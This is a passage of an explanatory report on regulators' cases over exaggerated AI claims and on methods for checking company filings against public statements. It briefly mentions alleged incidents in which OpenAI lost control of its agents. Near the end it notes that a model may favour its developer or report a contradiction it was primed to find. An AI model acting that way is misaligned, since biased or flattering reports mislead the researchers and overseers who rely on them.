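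The 53% figure covers only AI-written texts, so it does not show how often the detector mislabelled human writing as AI-written, an error that could get an innocent student punished. A detector that labelled everything as AI-written would score 100% on the test the FTC describes. The FTC's analysis also does not identify who ran the test or how many texts they used.

Workado took the model from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to CyberScoop, so anyone who knew which model it was could have tested it. CyberScoop also reports that Workado advertised a service that could "transform AI text into undetectable AI content". If that worked on Workado's own detector, the 98% accuracy claim could not hold for all AI text. The final order does not include a fine, but it bars Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence and requires it to post a description of that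 evidence and notify customers.

Evolv made scanners for the entrances of schools, hospitals and stadiums. According to the BBC, the company had claimed that they could detect all weapons, but the BBC's own investigations contradicted this. In October 2022, a student in New York carried a seven-inch knife through an Evolv scanner and later used it in a stabbing.

The school made the scanner more sensitive, but that only doubled the false alarm rate to 50%, Gizmodo reports from the FTC's court filing. Almost any detector can catch more weapons if it reacts to weaker signals, but more lunchboxes will then set it off. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false alarm rate at the same setting. The 50% is also ambiguous, because it could be a share of the students screened or of the alarms.

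Outsiders had found much of the evidence. Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims* credits one finding to a freedom-of-information request by IPVM, a firm that analyses security products. It adds that the BBC had found Evolv's claim of UK government testing and approval to be untrue. Such claims are especially easy to check because the supposed tester can deny them.

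The FTC began investigating Evolv in October 2023, according to StateScoop, and settled with it in November 2024. The settlement bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about its scanners, including their speed, their test results and their use of AI. The court papers show how loosely companies can use the term "AI". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) describes Evolv's scanner as a device that uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of hidden objects. AI may help interpret those signals, but it cannot recover information that the sensor does not pick up.

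### How firmly are the facts established?

Few of these cases have given a court the chance to decide whether the technology worked.

| Company | Main evidence | Status of the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Presto | Staff messages and the company's later filings | SEC findings neither admitted nor denied, but Presto's own filings confirm the use of human agents |
| Nate | Internal dashboard and contractors' work, as prosecutors describe them | Alleged; founder pleaded not guilty |
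| Workado | Accuracy test and the origin of the model | Alleged; neither admitted nor denied |
| Evolv | Missed knife, records request, journalists' investigations | Alleged; Evolv did not admit wrongdoing |

The evidence against Presto is the strongest of the four cases, because the company itself told investors about the workers, against its commercial interest. But the SEC needed to show only negligence for its main charge, so its order does not establish that Presto's managers meant to deceive anyone.

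Kubient, an advertising technology company, told investors in its initial public offering that its AI had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and prevented far more advertising fraud than competing products. The SEC alleged that the company had not analysed any actual data. The former chief executive pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison, but prosecutors described the crime as an accounting fraud, so his plea is not an admission of everything the SEC alleged about the software.

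In August 2026, California jurors convicted the founder of Block Bits, a cryptocurrency start-up, after he falsely told investors that its automatic trading platform was operating. Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud* reports that his co-founder testified against him under a plea agreement. The co-founder had a motive to please prosecutors, but would also have known whether the product existed. The case was not described as an AI case, but Nate's raises a similar question about whether a program was running at all. A jury can decide that, even if it would struggle to decide how intelligent the program was.

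### Shareholders' suits and Apple's Siri

Private investors bring cases too. Cornerstone Research, a consultancy, counted seven AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. These totals cover more than alleged exaggerations of what a company's AI can do. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that some shareholders sue because a company allegedly failed to warn them about the risks of its AI.

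The first major test for such a suit is the defendant's motion to dismiss. In ruling on it, the judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law. The ruling therefore doesn't establish whether the product worked. A judge may dismiss a suit because the claim was too vague or the evidence of intent too thin. Over the long run, a little under half of all federal securities class actions have ended in dismissal. Most of the rest have settled, and fewer than 1% have reached a verdict.

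Customers as well as shareholders can sue over a company's capability claims. In June 2024 Apple demonstrated a more personal version of Siri, its voice assistant, that could draw on a user's messages and emails to answer questions. It then used these features to advertise the iPhone 16. In March 2025 Apple postponed the features, and customers sued in federal court in California the same month, arguing that they had paid for features that did not exist. Apple agreed in 2026 to pay $250 million to settle the case, without admitting wrongdoing.

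Apple exposed the gap itself when it announced the delay. The dispute was about whether Apple had misled customers about when the features would arrive. The settlement doesn't show how well the new Siri worked in 2024, or whether Apple's managers knew they would miss their schedule. Its size doesn't measure dishonesty either. Presto paid nothing for a claim that was further from the truth, while Apple had sold millions of phones and could afford to pay.

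### Why are most of the companies small?

Most of the companies in these cases were small, with Apple and Tesla as exceptions. An administrative judge found Tesla's product names misleading after a contested hearing. None of the SEC and FTC cases described here was about a frontier model. The most common deception was to use the word "AI" to hide human labour or another company's technology. Quinn Emanuel traces this pattern to Theranos, the blood-testing company that ran most of its samples on modified commercial machines.

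Regulators choose cases they can prove, so the exposed cases don't show that large developers are more honest. Hidden workers leave plenty of proof, including contracts, wages and chat messages, and "no human involvement" also has a clear meaning. A claim that a model reasons like an expert is much harder to disprove, because the company can dispute the test, the prompts and the definition of an expert, and may have replaced the model before the case is over.

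A list of exposed companies can be misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 small AI companies make a false capability claim, as do five of ten large developers. If regulators expose 10% of the small offenders and 4% of the large ones, they will bring ten cases against small companies and, on average, 0.2 against large ones. The resulting list would probably include no large developers, even though they were five times as likely to make a false claim.

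The opposite conclusion would be just as unjustified. Large developers employ more lawyers and face more outside testing, so they may really make fewer flatly false claims. The enforcement record cannot settle the question because it omits claims that regulators examined and found true.

The number of cases also depends on regulators' priorities. The SEC brought 583 enforcement actions in its 2024 financial year, according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, and only a handful concerned AI washing. In February 2025 the agency set up a unit whose duties include combating AI fraud, but Quinn Emanuel notes that its wider enforcement programme may be shrinking, so a fall in cases would not be good evidence that companies had become more truthful.

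Journalists or independent researchers had raised doubts about Nate and Evolv before the government acted, and public test results could have warned buyers about IntelliVision. Regulators are much less likely to learn of a false claim that no outsider can test, such as one about an unreleased model.

California's suit against OpenAI is the most important case against a frontier developer in 2026. It concerns the company's assurances about how it tests its models, not how capable they are, and no court has ruled on the allegations. If the case reaches discovery, the state will be able to demand the logs of the incidents in which OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents. The state could learn from them what the models did and when OpenAI's staff noticed, which matters more for judging the company's assurances than the number of incidents does.

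## How should a researcher compare a filing with a public claim?

Outside researchers can't subpoena a company's emails, so they usually compare two published statements that seem to disagree. Often the statements are about different products, dates or measures. The steps below should reveal such differences before anyone makes an accusation.

1. Copy the public claim word for word, and record who made it, when, where and in answer to what question. Headlines are a poor substitute. The headline of The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Posts $19B in Revenue as Talks With the Pentagon Resume* (2026) turns an annualized figure into actual revenue, although Anthropic had earned only about a quarter of that sum in the whole of 2025.
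2. Find the company's other statements about the same system from about the same date. Check the model's name and version, and keep the statements that agree with the claim as well as those that conflict with it.
3. Write down what each statement counts, for which products and over what period, and whether it is about the past, the present or the future.
4. Grade each statement by the six properties of an informative statement, from the penalty for falsehood to outside verification. Grade the sentence and not the whole document, because a prospectus contains both audited accounts and vague warnings.
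5. Classify the pair as consistent, narrower, vaguer, different in quantity or contradictory.
6. Ask the company to explain the difference, and quote both statements in full. Companies can explain almost anything afterwards, so work out what else would be true if the explanation were right, and check that.
7. Look for a third source that could decide the question, preferably one that doesn't depend on either statement. If that source is secret, name it anyway, since a court or regulator may obtain it later.

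The third step takes the most work, because companies often use the same words for different measures. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported rapid growth in the number of customers spending over $100,000 a year, which it measured by annualizing their recent spending. A customer who spent about $8,400 in one month could qualify. The prospectus counts customers who brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. A researcher who put both counts on one chart could mistake the difference in definition for growth or decline in the business.

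Accounting rules allow similar differences between companies. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of some sales made this way. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* cites a source who estimated that OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's figure by 6% to 10%. That difference is worth correcting for, but it is far too small to explain the gap between the $65 billion a year that Anthropic was reporting and OpenAI's $40 billion.

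### Five possible results

| Class | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Both statements can be true, and they cover the same ground | Amodei's public doubts about AI weapons and his private emails to the Department of War |
| Narrower | The filing covers only part of what the public claim covers | Tesla's letter about one driving feature, and Musk's forecast for the whole car |
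| Vaguer | The filing lacks a number or date that the public claim has | AI "could pose" existential risks, and Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% |
| Different quantity | The statements measure different things | SpaceX's gigawatt for two data centres, and an estimate of 946 megawatts for one |
| Contradictory | No reasonable reading makes both true | Presto's 95% of orders without human help, and its later "over 70%" that needed an agent |

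The researcher should also record which statement is vaguer or narrower, since sometimes it is the public claim. A pair that could fit two classes should go in the milder one until the company has had a chance to reply. The milder classes can still matter. For example, if a company gives a number in interviews but only an adjective to investors, its evidence for the number may be weak, or its lawyers may just be cautious.

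### Searching EDGAR and court dockets

Full-text search in the SEC's EDGAR database covers filings since 2001. Quotation marks restrict a search to an exact phrase, and filters narrow the results by company, date and form type. Every company has an identification number (Anthropic's is 2130357), and searching by number finds filings made under a slightly different name. Searching for several terms for the same ability also helps, since a product described as "autonomous" in an advertisement may be "agentic" or "AI-assisted" in an annual report.

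A company may have submitted a filing even if a search doesn't find one. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reported that a full-text search on September 6 found no registration statement or draft from Anthropic since August 1. That was accurate, but the search could not find the confidential draft that Anthropic had submitted by the start of June.

Any page from a court case can lead a researcher to the rest of the filings. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed with four other groups in support of Anthropic, has the case number, 3:26-cv-01996, stamped across the top. Typing that number into PACER or CourtListener opens the docket of Anthropic's suit against the Department of War. The stamp also identifies the brief as document 202, filed on June 17, so a declaration from March will have a much lower number. Researchers should cite the document and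 page numbers, because a case can contain several declarations by the same witness.

### Comparing one version with the next

Comparing successive versions of a document can reveal changes that a keyword search would miss. On the cover of its first public prospectus, Anthropic said it had "applied to list" its shares on Nasdaq. By the third amendment, 22 days later, it said it had "been approved to list" them, and it had filled in the blank price range in the same paragraph. A reader who skimmed both covers would probably notice the new prices but could easily miss the approval.

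A word processor's comparison will also flag trivial changes. In the third amendment, for example, the risk factors start on page 30 instead of page 26. Researchers should remove the page numbers, split the text into sentences, and sort the changes into new numbers, new tenses, added or removed hedges, and deletions. They should compare each version with the one immediately before it, because a sentence can appear in one amendment and be gone in the next. Comparing only the first and last versions would not show that the first amendment added the passage on accelerating AI progress that Rijo reported.

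### Anthropic's revenue, sworn, announced and audited

Revenue makes a good first example, though it is not a capability, because Anthropic has since published accounts that a researcher can check the earlier claims against. On March 9, 2026, the company's finance chief, Krishna Rao, signed a declaration in the suit against the Department of War that put Anthropic's revenue at "exceeding $5 billion to date". But Anthropic had announced "run-rate revenue" of $14 billion in February, and Bloomberg reported $19 billion in early March.

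Run-rate revenue is a projection. As the programmer Willison (2026) explains, a company typically takes its most recent month and multiplies by twelve:

$14 billion ÷ 12 = about $1.17 billion in a month

$19 billion ÷ 12 = about $1.58 billion in a month

Rao's figure was total revenue since the company's founding, not a run-rate. flyingpenguin's *Where's Ed* (2026), a blog post, compares a run-rate to a speedometer and total revenue to an odometer. The two can still be checked against each other, just as someone who knows a car's speed throughout a journey can work out the distance.

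Ed Zitron, a writer and prominent critic of AI companies, did that calculation. He converted the run-rates reported from January 2025 to early March 2026 into monthly revenue and added them up, which gave about $6.66 billion for those fourteen months alone. In his blog post *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* (2026), he argued that a finance chief trying to impress a court would not have sworn to a figure 30% to 40% too low, and concluded that the run-rates overstated the business by around 25% to 35%.

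The charge was reasonable in March because run-rates have no standard definition, and a company could calculate one by multiplying its best week's revenue by 52. Willison argued the opposite in May. He pointed out that Anthropic had put its run-rates in fundraising announcements, that lying to investors would be securities fraud, and that a prospectus would soon reveal the real numbers.

The numbers support Willison. Sacra, citing the prospectus, puts 2025 revenue at $4.585 billion, including $2.545 billion from the first nine months. That leaves $2.040 billion for the last quarter, or $0.68 billion a month. The table repeats the calculation for the first three quarters of 2026. The July run-rate is from Cyprus Mail (2026), which attributes it to a person familiar with the matter.

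| Run-rate | Implied revenue in a month | Revenue in that quarter | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 billion, end of 2025 | $0.75 billion | $2.040 billion | $0.68 billion |
| $19 billion, early March 2026 | $1.58 billion | $4.731 billion | $1.58 billion |
| $47 billion, May 2026 | $3.92 billion | $11.555 billion | $3.85 billion |
| $65 billion, end of July 2026 | $5.42 billion | $16.956 billion | $5.65 billion |

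When sales are growing this fast, a run-rate from one moment should not exactly match a quarter's average, but an exaggeration of 25% to 35% would show up in every row. Sacra's figures for the first two quarters of 2026 add up to the $16.3 billion reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) had given nearly the same quarterly figures in August, based on documents for prospective investors. These reports all trace back to Anthropic's own books, so they confirm that Sacra copied the numbers correctly, but not that the books are right. Readers depend on the auditor to check the books, and the auditor normally audits the annual accounts but not the quarterly ones.

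So the run-rates were sound, and Zitron's sum was if anything slightly low. His arithmetic had correctly shown that two numbers did not fit together, but he doubted the wrong one. By March 9 Anthropic had earned far more than $5 billion:

| Period | Revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | $0.4 to $0.6 billion | Estimate from run-rates |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | Accounts in the prospectus |
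| January 1 to March 9, 2026 | $2.5 to $3.5 billion | Estimate from run-rates |
| Total | $7.5 to $8.7 billion | |

The estimate for the years before 2025 uses Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), which gives run-rates of $87 million for January 2024 and $1 billion for December 2024. Revenue for 2024 was about $370 million if it grew by a steady percentage each month, or about $540 million if it grew by a steady dollar amount. Revenue before 2024 must have been small, since Anthropic was earning only about $7 million a month at the start of 2024.

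Zitron also compared figures with different end dates. He set revenue for the whole first quarter beside Rao's total and concluded that Anthropic would have had to earn over 90% of its lifetime revenue in that quarter. But Rao signed three weeks before the quarter ended, and Anthropic probably earned about $1.5 billion in those weeks.

Rao may have sworn to so low a figure because his total ran only to December 2025, the end of the last full financial year. If so, revenue up to that date should be a little over $5 billion, and it is between $5.0 and $5.2 billion. Adding just January would have brought the total close to $6 billion. Rao also stated that he relied partly on records gathered by other staff, so he may have used a total from the year-end accounts without updating it.

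The fit is good but not conclusive. "Exceeding $5 billion" is true of any larger amount, so Rao may have chosen a safe round number. "To date" also normally means up to the day of signing, and a judge would have read it that way. Anthropic did not register as an "emerging growth company", a status that allows shorter accounts, so SEC rules require its prospectus to include audited income statements for three years. If revenue for 2023, 2024 and 2025 totals less than $5 billion, the December explanation is wrong, unless earlier revenue made up the difference. An email from whoever prepared Rao's figures would settle the question.

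The six properties help to explain why the sworn figure turned out to be the least informative of the three.

| Property | Rao's declaration | Run-rate announcements | Accounts for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for falsehood | Prison for perjury | Securities fraud claims | Strict liability to buyers of the shares |
| Hostile testing | The government's lawyers could have challenged it | Journalists tried, without the books | SEC staff and the banks' lawyers could ask for proof |
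| Specific wording | A minimum, with no clear end date | A rounded number, with no formula in the announcement | An exact sum for a fixed year |
| Speaker's knowledge | High | High | High |
| Against the company's interest | Unclear | No | No |
| Outside verification | None | None | An auditor |

It is unclear whether Rao had more reason to give a high total or a low one. A larger total would have shown the court a bigger business, as Zitron argued, but a smaller one made the threatened damage look worse. Rao warned in the same declaration that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". That sounds ruinous for a company that has earned $5 billion in its lifetime, but much less so for one whose accounts would show $33 billion in revenue for the next nine months.

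The sworn figure is therefore a different quantity from the run-rates and a vaguer version of the total in the accounts, so it contradicts neither. One could fairly criticize Rao for giving the court a misleading idea of the company's size with "to date", even though nothing he wrote was false.

### How much of Anthropic's code does Claude write?

In March 2025, at a Council on Foreign Relations event, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October, he said this was already true within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. The October claim is narrower because his forecast was not limited to those companies.

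Anthropic later published a lower figure in *When AI builds itself*, which reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. In a footnote, Anthropic explains that its leadership's estimate of 90% or more includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only lines merged for production use. Anthropic adds that it cannot trace the author of every line, and that other software automatically generated some of the lines not credited to Claude.

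An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a company merges 1,000 lines of code into its products in one month. Claude wrote 820 of them, other software generated 90, and people typed 90. Staff also use 1,000 other lines in scripts and experiments, and Claude wrote 980 of those.

| Measure | Calculation | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|
| Merged lines | 820 ÷ 1,000 | 82% |
| Merged lines, without the automatically generated ones | 820 ÷ 910 | 90% |
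| All lines, including scripts and experiments | 1,800 ÷ 2,000 | 90% |

All three would be honest answers to how much code Claude writes, so Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but the company has not published the data that would confirm it.

In its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code, but that sentence gives no number. The French technology site LeMagIT put one in the headline of its story on the prospectus, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* ("90% of Claude's code is now written by Claude") (Ducellier, 2026). The headline alone doesn't show that the figure came from the filing, because Anthropic's leaders had already given 90% in public. The headline also refers to Claude's code, which may not be the same as all of Anthropic's code. A researcher should search the prospectus for every percentage near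 the word "code" before deciding whether it contains a figure.

Compared with the public numbers, the phrase "a large and growing share" is vaguer. It would be false if Claude wrote 5% of the code, or if the share were falling, but it fits 60% as well as 90%. To compare the statements properly, a researcher would need Anthropic to define several things:

- whether it counts lines, files or completed changes;
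- whether it includes scripts, experiments and automatically generated code;
- who counts as the author when a person rewrites part of Claude's work;
- whether the share is of new code or of everything in the codebase;
- which teams and which months it covers.

AI could have written a much larger share of a company's new code than of its existing code. A company whose AI writes nearly all of this month's code may still depend mostly on code that people wrote years ago.

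Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, by default adds a line crediting Claude as co-author when it saves a change to a project's history, so anyone can count those lines in the code that Anthropic publishes. But developers can switch the label off, and the published code is a small and perhaps unrepresentative part of Anthropic's code. Anthropic's private change records would be much better evidence. The SEC's staff may also have asked the company to support the sentence, in which case the answer should appear in their correspondence.

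Even an agreed percentage of code written by Claude would not measure how much of the engineering it does. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. People still chose most of the goals and reviewed the results. A claim that AI writes 90% of a company's code does not mean the company could manage with a tenth of its engineers.

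### Google and the "rapid decline" of the open web

In September 2025, Google seemed to make a damaging admission in court. The US Justice Department wanted a federal judge in Virginia to make the company sell part of its advertising technology business. Google's lawyers wrote that "the open web is already in rapid decline" and that a sale would make things worse. A few months earlier, a senior Google executive had said the web was thriving. Website owners were complaining that the AI answers in Google's search results were reducing their traffic, and they took the lawyers' statement as proof.

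Google replied that its lawyers had meant display advertising on the open web, such as the banners beside a news article. Advertisers were moving their money elsewhere, including to streaming television. A researcher can test this explanation against the filing. The rest of the lawyers' sentence is about publishers who rely on "open-web display advertising revenue", and the case was about the technology for selling those ads. The explanation fits, although the lawyers' words were broader than what Google says they meant.

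Advertising spending and website visits can move in opposite directions. The statement was also in a brief, and a decline in the market helped Google's argument against a sale, so it was not a statement against interest. It provides almost no evidence about how AI answers affect websites. Publishers' visitor records would be a much better source.

The alarm was false, but critics were right to ask, because the quoted phrase looked like a clear contradiction on its own. Another clause in the same sentence made that reading doubtful.

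### Would someone else reach the same result?

A researcher comparing only two statements can explain every judgment, but with hundreds of pairs, readers need some evidence that another person would have classified them the same way. Two people should code the pairs separately, using written definitions and an agreed set of practice examples. Hiding the companies' names, where the text allows it, makes it harder for a coder to be stricter with a company they dislike.

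The simplest score is the percentage of pairs on which the coders agree, but they would agree on some pairs even if they guessed. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose that each coder labels 50% of the pairs consistent, 5% contradictory, and 15% each narrower, vaguer and different in quantity. Two coders who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 32% of the pairs:

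0.50² + 3 × 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.32

If the real coders agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.32) ÷ (1 − 0.32), or about 0.71. By a common rule of thumb, a score above 0.8 is good and one below about 0.67 is too low to support firm conclusions.

Two coders can have a decent overall agreement score and still disagree about contradictions, the most serious class. Among 100 pairs, each coder might find five contradictions but agree on only two of them, and kappa could still be 0.71. Researchers should report agreement on contradictions separately, and calculate all the scores before the coders discuss their differences. A third person can then decide the disputed pairs.

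### Using language models to find the claims

A language model can search several 300-page prospectuses for capability claims in minutes. Invented quotations are the easiest of its errors to catch, because a simple program can check whether each passage it returns appears, character for character, in the original. This check is worthwhile even when the model has the right document. Claude gave Anthropic's lawyers a false title and the wrong authors for an article, even though it had the correct link.

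An exact quotation can still mislead if the model cuts it short. Words such as "may", "up to" and "designed to" often come at the start or end of a passage, and omitting one can make a qualified statement look unqualified. A person should read the sentences before and after each passage used in a comparison.

Missing claims are harder to notice. To estimate how many there are, a researcher can read a random sample of the sentences that the model rejected. Suppose that a model goes through 10,300 sentences and picks out 300, of which 285 really contain capability claims. The researcher then reads 200 of the 10,000 rejected sentences and finds four claims. That is only 2%, but 2% of 10,000 is 200 missed claims:

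285 ÷ (285 + 200) = about 59% of all claims found

Four is also a small number to base an estimate on. The true number of missed claims could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 500, so the model may have found between 36% and 84% of the claims. A researcher who planned to write that a company "never mentions" a danger would need a larger sample and should also search for the relevant terms by hand.

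The model's developer may also be the company under study. A researcher can test whether Claude favours Anthropic, or GPT favours OpenAI, by giving the same documents to models from two or three developers and comparing the results. The instructions should not mention the suspected contradiction, because a model told what the researcher hopes to find may report it even if it isn't there. If the researcher publishes the instructions and names the exact version of each model, others can repeat the search.
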